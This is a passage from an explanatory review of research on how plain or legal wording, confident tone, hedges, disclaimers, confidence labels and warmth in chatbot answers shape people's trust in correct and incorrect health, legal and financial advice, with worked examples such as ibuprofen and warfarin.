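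Readers may also have attributed the difficulty to the law and discounted that difficulty, much as the students discounted the faded print. Or the wording may have made little difference, and people may have preferred the chatbot because it sounded more certain or recommended something they liked better.

Choosing between these explanations would take an experiment that changes the wording of legal advice and nothing else. Here is an invented pair of answers for a tenant in England whose landlord failed to protect their deposit:

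| Plain wording | Legal wording |
|---|---|
| Your landlord had 30 days to protect your deposit. If they missed that deadline, you can ask a court to order compensation. | The statutory period for protecting a tenancy deposit is 30 days. Upon non-compliance, the tenant may petition a court for pecuniary compensation. |

Both answers have 22 words in two sentences. They score about 34 and 47 on the Lix index, a gap nearly as large as the one between the lawyers and the chatbot. A wrong version of each could give the period as 90 days. The researchers would also show each answer in either clear or slightly faint text. Faint text is harder to read even though the wording is the same, but it must not be so faint that readers notice the faintness and discount it.

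The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Plain or legal wording? | Clear or faint text? |
|---|---|---|
| Ease makes advice seem true | Plain scores higher | Clear scores higher |
| Legal words signal expertise | Legal scores higher, mostly for the source's knowledge | Clear may score slightly higher |
| The original answers differed in tone or advice | Little difference | Little difference |

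The researchers could also tell some raters beforehand that the law itself uses these terms. If those raters marked the legal wording down less than the others did, they were probably making allowance for its difficulty. The researchers could check whether the Lix index was misleading by asking another group how easy the original answers were to read.

If legal wording raised ratings of the 90-day answer as much as those of the 30-day answer, it would clearly be inflating ratings. If people understood the plain version better but rated the legal version higher, a company that trained its chatbot on those ratings would make it less useful.

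### Headings, lists and jargon

None of these experiments tested headings or lists on their own. Some leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes adjust for headings and lists, but the adjustment relies on answers that also differ in other ways.

An experiment on layout could present the same sentences as a paragraph, as a list, and as a list with headings. Researchers should not shorten the sentences for the lists, because that could change the advice. For example, "Ibuprofen is not safe with warfarin unless your doctor agrees" might become two bullet points, "Avoid ibuprofen" and "Talk to your doctor", which omit that the doctor could approve it. Raters who disliked the list might then be objecting to the missing condition rather than the layout.

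A good layout also has benefits that an accuracy rating would not measure. Someone with a sore back who is skimming an answer on a phone may find the warning about bleeding sooner if it has its own heading. Researchers could measure how long people take to find it.

The evidence on jargon is somewhat more direct. Oppenheimer used a sociology abstract full of jargon, and students thought more highly of its author when he replaced the longest words. He cautions that experts might react differently, because they find their own field's terms easy to read and may take plain wording as a sign that the author is an outsider. Some laypeople know specialist terms too. A person who has taken warfarin for years may already know that an INR test measures how long blood takes to clot, and a long explanation would only slow them down. A study of jargon should therefore ask raters which terms they already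 know.

### Advice that sounds right

Advice can also be easy to accept because it fits what people already believe. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, asked 1,502 US adults to judge advice that supposedly came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The text was the same for every source. In two of the scenarios, half the participants read intuitive advice and half read advice that was surprising but accurate.

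One scenario was about lowering cholesterol. The intuitive advice was to eat less saturated fat, while the surprising advice allowed full-fat dairy and recommended fewer carbohydrates. The other scenario was about chest discomfort. The intuitive advice was to seek emergency care at once, while the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux, because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

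People rated the intuitive advice more credible, at 3.46 out of 5 compared with 3.12. The gap was 0.20 points for cholesterol and 0.48 for chest discomfort. Landrum and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the higher risk, but the study used only one scenario at each level of risk, so something else about chest discomfort could be responsible.

In the study, the intuitiveness of the advice clearly mattered more than its source when people judged whether the patient should follow it. Intuitiveness explained about 5% of the variation in those judgments, and source explained about 1%. On credibility, each explained about 3%, and the human nurse's lead over the AI nurse (3.53 to 3.13) was slightly larger than the lead of intuitive advice. PsyPost's headline that "the intuitiveness of the advice matters most" (Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*) is therefore true for only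 one of the two main measures.

Preferring the intuitive advice may have been reasonable. A layperson can't examine someone with chest discomfort, and an unnecessary trip to hospital is far less serious than an untreated heart attack, so with no other information it makes sense to be wary of advice to stay at home.

The participants never saw incorrect advice, so, as Landrum told Dolan, the study did not test whether people can tell when AI advice is right or wrong. But it does show how such a test could mislead researchers. If most of the wrong answers are surprising and most of the correct ones are intuitive, people can tell them apart by choosing whatever sounds right, and will seem more discerning than they are. The ibuprofen question helps avoid this problem because its wrong answer, "absolutely fine", is probably what many people expect of an everyday painkiller sold without a prescription.

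## Testing the effect of a confident tone

"Absolutely fine" may also persuade people through the confidence heuristic, because its certainty suggests knowledge.

In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one. An adviser's confidence affected how much the students thought the adviser knew and, in the third experiment, how many correct predictions they thought the adviser had made.

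That preference can be costly even if both advisers are right equally often. If an adviser gives each of ten stocks a 95% chance of rising and only seven rise, a client who put their savings into one of them believed the risk of a fall was one in twenty when it was closer to one in three.

### When certainty is a fair guide

Trusting confident advisers is reasonable if advisers sound surer when they know more. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that people's confidence often goes together with accuracy, but that the link can be weak or absent.

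A chatbot's hedging also gives some indication of whether its answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. Answers with a hedge such as "I think" or "might" were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one, so a reader would have been right to trust the hedged answers less.

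The models rarely hedged. About three-quarters of their wrong answers had no hedge, and the wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56). A hedge was a useful warning that an answer might be wrong, but readers could infer little about an answer's accuracy from the lack of one.

The models also hedged too little when a question left out information they needed. One full question asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and the shortened version asked, "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification on about a third of the shortened questions and answered most of the rest as if nothing were missing. Shortening the questions raised their error rate from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the share of wrong answers they hedged rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, which was not a significant difference. The researchers' instruction to answer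 "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging, and the leading commercial chatbots may behave differently.

### When people learn about the mistakes

People can lose trust in a confident adviser who proves to be wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this on college students in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In the version that the British Psychological Society describes, two witnesses gave evidence about a car accident, and the students found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, the students found the unconfident one more credible.

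MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this by suggesting that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they learn otherwise. Once they can see whether an adviser's confidence matches the facts, they judge the adviser on that.

Sah and colleagues tested how much this depends on feedback. In their second experiment, 377 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their head and shoulders. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen full-body photographs, then suggested a ten-pound range. The adviser was right about all five photographs or wrong about all five, and claimed to be either about 95% or about 30% confident. Some participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, and others never found out. At the end, they rated the adviser's credibility:

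| | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free feedback, adviser right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Free feedback, adviser wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| No feedback, right and wrong advisers combined | 3.54 | 3.20 |

With feedback, confidence did not significantly help the accurate adviser, and it hurt the inaccurate one. Without feedback, people preferred the confident adviser and could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones.

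The researchers also measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

**Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|**

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, is advised 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 0.75. Without feedback, people gave advice from confident advisers an average weight of 0.93 and advice from unconfident ones 0.60.

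A third group could buy feedback with lottery tickets earned for accurate guesses. This group most resembles chatbot users, who can usually check an answer if they are willing to take the time. On average, participants bought feedback 1.58 times out of five when the adviser was unconfident, but only 0.63 times when the adviser was confident. A confident tone thus discouraged checking that could have exposed a mistake. Participants in this group also followed confident advisers more (0.77 compared with 0.54), but confidence had no significant effect on how credible they rated the advisers, so a study that collected only ratings would have missed the effect.

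People who ask chatbots for advice seldom get clear feedback. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* calls the feedback we usually get in life "spotty, delayed, and biased". Chatbot companies often can't provide better feedback because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, conversation records contain little information about what users later decide.

Users notice some mistakes. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month, and 81% said a chatbot had given them false or inaccurate information in the past 30 days, though a third of those said it happened rarely. These figures cover only the mistakes people recognised. Someone who knows their own town will spot a restaurant that doesn't exist, but they may never learn that an answer about a drug interaction was wrong.

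### Hedges in medical answers

The confident advisers in these experiments gave percentages, but chatbots mostly express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such wording on 404 US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer unaided, and could use any source they liked.

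Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, so the model is now outdated. They chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of the text was the same for all three groups.

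| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to rely on the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Final answers that were correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

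First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI, their confidence in its answers and their willingness to rely on it, compared with no hedges. People also gave more correct answers when the AI used first-person hedges. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these measures. Neither kind changed how trustworthy people believed the AI to be, so a study that measured only trustworthiness would have found no effect of hedging.

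When the researchers compared first-person and impersonal hedges directly, the two differed significantly only in people's willingness to rely on the AI, so the results don't clearly show that first-person hedges work better. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones. The drop in the first-person group, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was smaller and not significant.

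One possible reason is that "I'm not sure" made people doubt the AI as a whole, while "It's not clear" made them doubt the particular answer. When asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed its limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often mentioned a hard question or conflicting information.

The exact words probably matter too. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the figures shown are multiples of four, which suggests that each is based on only about 25 judgements, so small differences between phrases may be due to chance. But the overall range is very wide. Steyvers and colleagues also found that people were more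 confident in an answer when its explanation sounded more certain.

### What hedging costs

A hedge on a correct answer can lead people to reject good advice. Kim and colleagues looked at this in an exploratory analysis of how often people's final answers were correct:

| | Unhedged answer | Hedged answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% | −3.0 points |
| First-person hedge, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% | +8.4 points |
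| Impersonal hedge, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% | −11.7 points |
| Impersonal hedge, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% | +15.2 points |

Hedges helped overall because the AI was wrong half the time. Suppose that it is right in a proportion *p* of its answers. By these estimates, adding an impersonal hedge at random changes the share of correct final answers, in percentage points, by:

**15.2 × (1 − p) − 11.7 × p**

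If *p*, the probability that the chatbot is right, is 0.5, hedging gains 1.8 points, but it loses 9.0 points if *p* is 0.9. Impersonal hedges break even at a *p* of about 0.57 and first-person hedges, by the same reasoning, at about 0.74. These thresholds are rough, but a chatbot that is usually right would probably do harm by hedging at random.

Hedges are much more useful when they fall mainly on wrong answers, but this is hard to arrange. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared two ways of placing hedges in a task that people did with an AI partner. In the first, the researchers used their knowledge of the AI's mistakes to hedge only wrong statements, and people's acceptance of its correct statements barely changed (79% without the hedges and 74% with them). In the second, the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, and acceptance fell by 15.8 points for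 the mistakes it hedged and by 18.4 points for correct statements overall. Neither drop was statistically significant, so it is unclear how much this kind of hedging reduces acceptance of correct statements.

Even well-placed hedges help only people who can act on their doubts. In the first-person group of Kim and colleagues' experiment, people searched the internet for 34.1% of the questions with hedged answers, compared with 23.0% of the other questions. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges were right only 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people who had no AI and mostly searched for themselves.

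### Confidence labels

A chatbot can also display a confidence level outside the answer, as a label or percentage. Warren and colleagues tested this in their large experiment. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

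Some people saw no indicator and some saw only source icons. The others saw a sign of high or low confidence in one of four forms:

| Form | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text label | High | Low |
| More prominent bubble | High | Low |
| Percentage | 85% | 30% |
| Source icons with wording (plant example) | "Plant experts agree" | "Not many sources list these same instructions" |

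With the four forms combined, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers had the same averages, 3.77 and 3.62. Both effects are small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, but signs of high confidence raised ratings as much as being right did. The researchers found no significant interaction between confidence and correctness, so there is no evidence that the signs raised ratings of right and wrong answers by different amounts. A wrong answer with high confidence would then score about the same as a right answer with low confidence.

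The result is weak evidence about tone because three of the four forms of indicator didn't change the answer's wording. The fourth did, but it also added source icons and claimed that experts or sources agreed, which gave people a reason to believe the answer apart from its tone. The effect of high versus low confidence did not differ significantly between the four forms. That gives no sign that wording works differently from labels, but it doesn't show that wording has an effect by itself. The comparison also left out people who saw no indicator, so it can't show whether high-confidence indicators raised ratings or low-confidence ones lowered them.

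In Warren and colleagues' study, the effect of the confidence level on perceived accuracy did not vary significantly by topic, though people were more sceptical of the medical answers overall. This analysis doesn't support the statement in their discussion that confidence indicators appeared less effective for medical questions.

Eight people interviewed before the experiment disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check again. Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels, but in the experiment, people who saw percentages trusted the chatbot least.

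Other experiments suggest that people respond to the certainty an AI displays. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about 0.25 points more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high rather than low. Whether its advice was right made a difference of only about 0.14 points. The level of detail at which an AI shows uncertainty may matter too. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with an AI more, and felt surer of their own answers, when it showed uncertainty for each token (a word or part of a word) than when it showed uncertainty for the relations between things. Their reported confidence in the AI's answers was about the same either way.

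When Warren and colleagues told people whether the answer had been right, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Trust also fell more, on average, among people who had seen high confidence. That fits the earlier experiments with witnesses and advisers, though these people may have lost more trust only because they started with more.

### Disclaimers

Hedges and labels can vary from answer to answer, but a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" usually appears with every answer, so it doesn't help readers tell which ones to doubt.

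More detailed warnings can reduce trust without making people more confident in deciding when to use AI. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* showed 500 US adults sample health conversations with that line underneath. Of these, 384 first read cards describing particular risks of AI, with examples. They trusted AI less for health information than those who had not read the cards (2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13), and cards about health risks reduced trust more than cards about general risks. Card readers' confidence in deciding when to use AI did not differ significantly from that of the others (3.85 compared with 3.97).

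Everyone saw the standard disclaimer, so the experiment can't show whether it has any effect. Participants also rated their trust in AI in general and did not judge right and wrong answers, so the cards might have made them distrust good advice as much as bad.

People may discount a warning if they think it exists to protect the company. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants saw even the AI's hedges this way. One thought the AI expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility" if it was wrong.

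A disclaimer can also distort a comparison between topics. Warren and colleagues ended every medical answer with advice to consult a healthcare professional, but did not add a disclaimer to answers about plants or physics. That advice may have caused some of the scepticism about the medical answers.

### One answer in three versions

Here is how a chatbot might answer the question about ibuprofen and warfarin in each style:

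| | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor agrees. Together they can cause serious bleeding. | You can take ibuprofen with warfarin. Together they don't cause bleeding. |
| Calibrated hedge | Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor agrees. Together they can cause serious bleeding, though I can't say how likely that is for you without knowing your medical history. | I think you can take ibuprofen with warfarin, but I'm not sure whether they interact. Check with a pharmacist first. |
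| Blanket disclaimer | The flat assertion, followed by "AI can make mistakes. Please consult a doctor." | The flat assertion, followed by "AI can make mistakes. Please consult a doctor." |

The calibrated version of the correct advice states the danger firmly and hedges only on the size of the risk. Similarly, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives two points out of five to an answer that just tells people to consult a doctor, and four to one whose confidence matches the evidence.

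Suppose that people rate the flat correct answer 5 out of 7 for accuracy and the flat wrong one 4, and that a hedge or disclaimer takes one point off either rating. If a chatbot hedges a share *c* of its correct answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones, the gap between their average ratings is:

**Gap = 1 + (w − c)**

| | Correct answers hedged | Wrong answers hedged | Average rating, correct | Average rating, wrong | Gap |
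|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat assertions | 0% | 0% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Blanket disclaimers | 100% | 100% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Hedges as in *Wrong with Confidence* | 11% | 25% | 4.9 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Well-placed hedges | 10% | 80% | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

When a chatbot states every answer flatly, right and wrong answers both keep their high ratings. Adding the same disclaimer to every answer lowers all the ratings, or none if people have stopped noticing it, and doesn't help anyone tell right from wrong. Hedges widen the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers only if they appear more often in wrong ones. The five open-weight models placed their hedges so poorly that the gap would grow by just 0.1 points. Hedges also can't help when the chatbot has no indication that its answer might be wrong.

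Researchers who test hedges and disclaimers have to check whether the added words change the advice. Adding "Please consult a doctor" makes the wrong answer about ibuprofen much safer, because anyone who does so before taking a tablet will probably hear about the risk. Raters who then score that answer higher may be right. "AI can make mistakes" avoids this problem because it doesn't recommend any action.

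### Law and money

In Warren and colleagues' survey, 79% of respondents considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health, 77% about legal matters and 72% about financial planning. But neither their experiment nor Kim and colleagues' included a legal or financial question. Price and Stone studied financial advisers, but they varied the advisers' probability estimates rather than the wording of the advice.

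The health results may not carry over to law, where a correct answer often has to express doubt. When the tenant's landlord had agreed to a dog despite a "no pets" clause, the lawyer warned that the argument would be hard to make. A fair test would therefore use a settled point of law, such as the deadline for protecting a deposit, and vary only how firmly the answer states it.

Investors can see how their investments perform, but this feedback can mislead them about which adviser to trust. An adviser who says a stock is certain to rise will often look right in a rising market, and the client may trust that adviser more the next time.

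## Testing the effect of warmth

When a person on warfarin asks a chatbot about taking ibuprofen for back pain, opening the reply with "I'm so sorry your back is giving you trouble" adds no information about ibuprofen, but it may still make the advice that follows seem better.

Psychologists often describe impressions of other people in terms of warmth, which is whether someone seems to mean well, and competence, which is whether they seem able to do what they intend. Susan Fiske and colleagues based a well-known theory of stereotypes on these two dimensions in 2002, and Yazan and colleagues are among the researchers who now apply them to chatbots. People need both in an adviser, because a kind friend who knows nothing about warfarin is little help, and an expert trying to sell ibuprofen may be worse.

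The halo effect is the tendency to let one good impression influence judgements of other qualities, so people who like an adviser also tend to think the adviser is competent. If this effect applies to chatbots, a sympathetic opening will raise ratings of accuracy as well as kindness.

But people can also see someone as warm and incompetent, and the earlier research Yazan and colleagues cite is mixed. In a Chinese survey, warmth had a stronger link to trust in AI than competence did. In a persuasion study, however, people who wanted to be accurate were swayed more by sources that seemed competent but cold than by sources that seemed warm but incompetent. Another study found that smiling emoticons in formal messages made the writer seem less competent and no warmer.

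### Wording that people find empathetic

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* examines which wording goes with high empathy ratings. The researchers took 65 of the questions that Ayers and colleagues had used, along with the answers from Reddit physicians and ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 US adults read one question and one answer, and rated the answer as if they had asked the question themselves. The researchers told them that either a physician or a chatbot had written it, which was true in about half of the cases. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

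| Actual author | Stated author | Empathy | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Physician | 3.65 | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 3.10 | 2.76 |

The physician label raised empathy ratings by about 0.3 points, whether a physician or the chatbot had written the answer. The text had a larger effect than the label: the chatbot's answers scored about a point higher than the physicians' under either label. People normally know when they are using a chatbot, so the rating its answers received under the chatbot label (3.30) is a better guide to how empathetic they would seem in practice than their rating under the physician label (3.65).

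The effect of the label is less certain than the effect of the text. The researchers excluded everyone who could not correctly name the stated author afterwards. Of the people who remained, 978 had seen the physician label and 476 the chatbot label. If the groups started out equal, the researchers excluded far more people from the chatbot group, and the people left in the two groups may have differed from each other.

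Eleven trained research assistants, who did not know who had written the answers, then scored them for 13 features. The chatbot's answers had more of almost everything. In the table, a positive number means more of the feature in the chatbot's answers, and anything above 0.8 counts as a large difference:

| Feature | Difference (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Seems hurried | −1.82 |
| Listens and responds to the particular person | 1.57 |
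| Collaborative language | 1.56 |
| Encourages follow-up | 1.44 |
| Medical information | 1.28 |
| Non-judgemental language | 0.84 |
| Validates feelings or expresses concern | 0.79 |
| Praises the person for seeking help | 0.66 |
| Reassures | 0.44 |

The largest differences between the physicians' and the chatbot's answers had little to do with sympathy. The physicians' answers may have seemed hurried largely because they were short, about a quarter as long as the chatbot's in the original study. The chatbot also gave more medical information, so it may have deserved some of its higher ratings for quality and trust. Praise was rare even in the chatbot's answers, averaging 1.26 on a scale from 1 to 3.

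The researchers also compared the chatbot's answers with one another, and the physicians' with one another, to see which seemed most empathetic. They grouped features that tended to occur together, and one group contained validation, reassurance, listening, praise, attention to feelings and non-judgemental language. Answers with more of these features got higher empathy ratings in both sets. Unhurried, collaborative wording also predicted higher ratings for the chatbot. Together, all the groups of features explained 22% of the variation in the chatbot's empathy ratings and 62% in the physicians'. Because praise and validation fell into the same group, the analysis can't show whether praise would help on its own.

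Recognisably empathetic wording is also only one way of being kind. One question came from a frightened 28-year-old with a possible narrowing of the aorta, who had read that people whose condition goes untreated in infancy live to 35 on average. Both answers began with sympathy. ChatGPT called the anxiety understandable, described the condition and suggested seeing a mental health professional, but did not discuss the figure. The physician was blunter but addressed what the person was afraid of, explaining that the figure came from people who never get treatment and promising that the patient would not suddenly drop dead.

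Nobody checked the accuracy of the answers, so the study can't show whether the kinder ones were also more correct.

### Separate raters for empathy and quality

When the same person rates an answer's empathy and its quality, the two scores may agree because of a halo effect, in which the rater's impression of one trait influences their rating of the other. One remedy is to have different people give the two ratings.

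In a German study, *Professional Quality and Empathy of Responses Provided by AI and Dentists* (2025), Pfeiffer-Grötz, Schäfer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and dentists to answer ten common questions in four short sentences each. The questions covered matters such as bleeding gums and fear of treatment. Fifty patients from a clinic's waiting area rated the answers for empathy, and 30 other dentists rated them for professional quality. Neither group knew who had written which answer.

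On scales from 1 to 4, the chatbot averaged 3.23 for empathy and 3.50 for quality. The three dentists whose answers the researchers used scored between 1.73 and 2.14 for empathy, and between 1.79 and 2.21 for quality. Across the answers, the patients' empathy ratings correlated with the dentists' quality ratings at 0.81.

Pfeiffer-Grötz and colleagues suggest that a halo effect may be partly responsible, since patients may have taken clear, well-structured answers as a sign of empathy. But a halo effect among patients cannot influence dentists' ratings, so the answers that patients found kind must also have had something dentists valued, which could be sound content or simply clear writing. If the dentists' ratings are a fair measure of correctness, warmth had high cue validity here, and a patient who chose the kindest answer would usually have chosen a good one.

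That conclusion rests on only four writers. The chatbot came first on both scales, which by itself would produce much of the correlation. The researchers used one dentist for each level of experience, so one brusque writer could have had a large effect. Because the study compared a chatbot with dentists, it also doesn't show whether a chatbot's warmer answers are more accurate than its cooler ones, which people who use only a chatbot need to know.

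### False claims in a conversational style

People also gave more credit to false health claims, such as the one about ginger and cancer, when the chatbot was highly conversational. Liao and Sundar report in *Chat but Verify* that they registered their plan for that experiment in advance, which makes the result less likely to be a chance finding picked from many analyses. They told participants that the task was to help test a new AI health assistant, and each person sent it one question from a prepared list.

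Liao and Sundar explain the effect by proposing that people usually think of machines as mechanical and unable to detect emotions, and that a conversational manner makes this belief less active. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, they attributed the effect to social presence, the feeling of being with someone, so the explanation is less settled than the effect.

Conversational style overlaps with warmth but isn't the same. Sundar told McVerry that a chatbot's answers seem closely tailored to the user's question, and people may find such answers more credible even if the tone is cool.

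The experiment also tested whether letting people check the answer would reduce misplaced trust. One group had no way to check, a second saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, a third had to click a button to check the answer before going on, and a fourth could choose whether to click one. Nearly half of the fourth group clicked. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a button.

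People who click voluntarily may already be more doubtful, so checking may not have caused their lower trust. The required button is a better test because participants had no choice, but McVerry doesn't report the two buttons' results separately. A useful check should also raise people's trust in correct answers, but this experiment included no correct answers.

### Agreement with right and wrong answers

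*The Decision to Verify* does include correct answers. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer, of which three were right and three were wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot's answer was the Anopheles mosquito.

About half of the participants used a neutral chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and the rest used a warm one. The chatbot created the warm answers by rewriting the neutral ones. The rewritten answers began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could also search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

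| Outcome | Warmth multiplied the odds by | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| Agreed with the chatbot, all answers | 1.6 | 0.077 |
| Chose the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | 0.7 | 0.347 |
| Chose the right answer, all questions | 1.2 | 0.225 |

Doubling the odds is a sizeable effect. Someone who would otherwise agree with half of the chatbot's answers would agree with two-thirds of them.

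The researchers stress that warmth increased agreement with wrong answers, because only that result was statistically significant. But the estimated increase for right answers is nearly the same, and the small difference could easily be chance. The results fit an equal increase for both at least as well as they fit a larger increase for wrong answers. An equal increase would do more good than harm if the chatbot were usually right, but in this study it was wrong half the time.

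Warmth did not significantly change how many questions people got right. This can happen even if people agreed more often with the warm chatbot's wrong answers, because each question had four options and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

Warmth also did not detectably change whether people checked the chatbot's answers. That depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants opening ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. When the researchers asked how people had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth. Three counted it in the chatbot's favour and four against, including one who found it "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". The researchers conclude that warmth works subconsciously, but people may not have thought it worth mentioning.

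The Indian community health workers reacted much more strongly, following 90% of a friendly chatbot's wrong advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* compares the friendly tone to a colleague's nod of agreement, and says it led the workers to follow advice on questions such as vaccination schedules without reflection. The workers said the official tone, which was unfamiliar, made them pause and compare the advice with what they knew. If they paused because the tone was unfamiliar, the effect might wear off with use. Laypeople who pause may also lack the knowledge to check the advice.

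### An extroverted financial adviser

The evidence on financial advice comes from *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025). University volunteers played investors described in short stories, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. A chatbot asked each volunteer about the investor's preferences, then discussed the shares of four companies, one at a time. Afterwards, the volunteer ranked the four shares. A financial expert had already ranked them by how many of the investor's three preferences each one met.

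The comparison of personalities included 31 people, who each tried an extroverted and a conscientious adviser:

| | Extroverted | Conscientious | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the expert's ranking (−1 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.26 | – |
| Willing to use the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 4.89 | 0.005 |
| Overall satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.58 | 5.27 | 0.179 |
| Emotional trust (1 to 7) | 5.15 | 5.04 | 0.600 |
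| Trust in competence (1 to 7) | 6.08 | 5.96 | 0.538 |

In their abstract, Takayanagi and colleagues write that users were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser and had more emotional trust in it, although it gave worse advice. In the full sample, neither satisfaction nor emotional trust differed significantly between the advisers. Among people whose preferences both advisers had largely understood, emotional trust did differ (5.24 against 4.71), but satisfaction did not. The difference in willingness to use the advisers is much better supported and would remain significant after a strict correction for the seven questions that participants answered about each adviser.

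The evidence that people made worse choices with the extroverted adviser is weak. The measure of agreement between a participant's ranking and the expert's was Spearman's correlation. For four shares without ties, it is:

**ρ = 1 − Σd² / 10**

Here d is the difference between a share's places in the two rankings. If a participant swaps the expert's first and second choices, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.8. A complete reversal gives −1. With so few shares, one person's score can vary widely by chance. If everyone ranked at random, individual scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.58. A gap of 0.14 between two averages of about 30 scores would then be around one standard error, which chance could easily produce. Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for this gap.

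Even if the gap is real, warmth may not be the cause, because the advisers also differed in confidence and content. The researchers told the extroverted adviser to be high in extroversion, agreeableness and openness, and low in neuroticism and conscientiousness. They gave the conscientious adviser the opposite traits. So the instructions that made the extroverted adviser friendly may also have made it careless. It used more positive words and fewer uncertain ones, and the researchers found that it emphasised an investment's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks. Seven participants described it as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious adviser as analytical but less confident.

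The chatbot was also small and is now dated (Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024), so a current one might sound cheerful without leaving out the drawbacks. But a company that gives its chatbot a friendly persona should check whether the advice has changed too, and so should developers who train models to be warm.

Users may not notice such a change. In a companion experiment, participants matched the expert's ranking much better when the adviser had largely understood their preferences and took them into account than when it ignored them (0.48 against 0.11). But they did not rate the better adviser significantly higher on any of the seven questions.

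### A warm chatbot that persuaded people less

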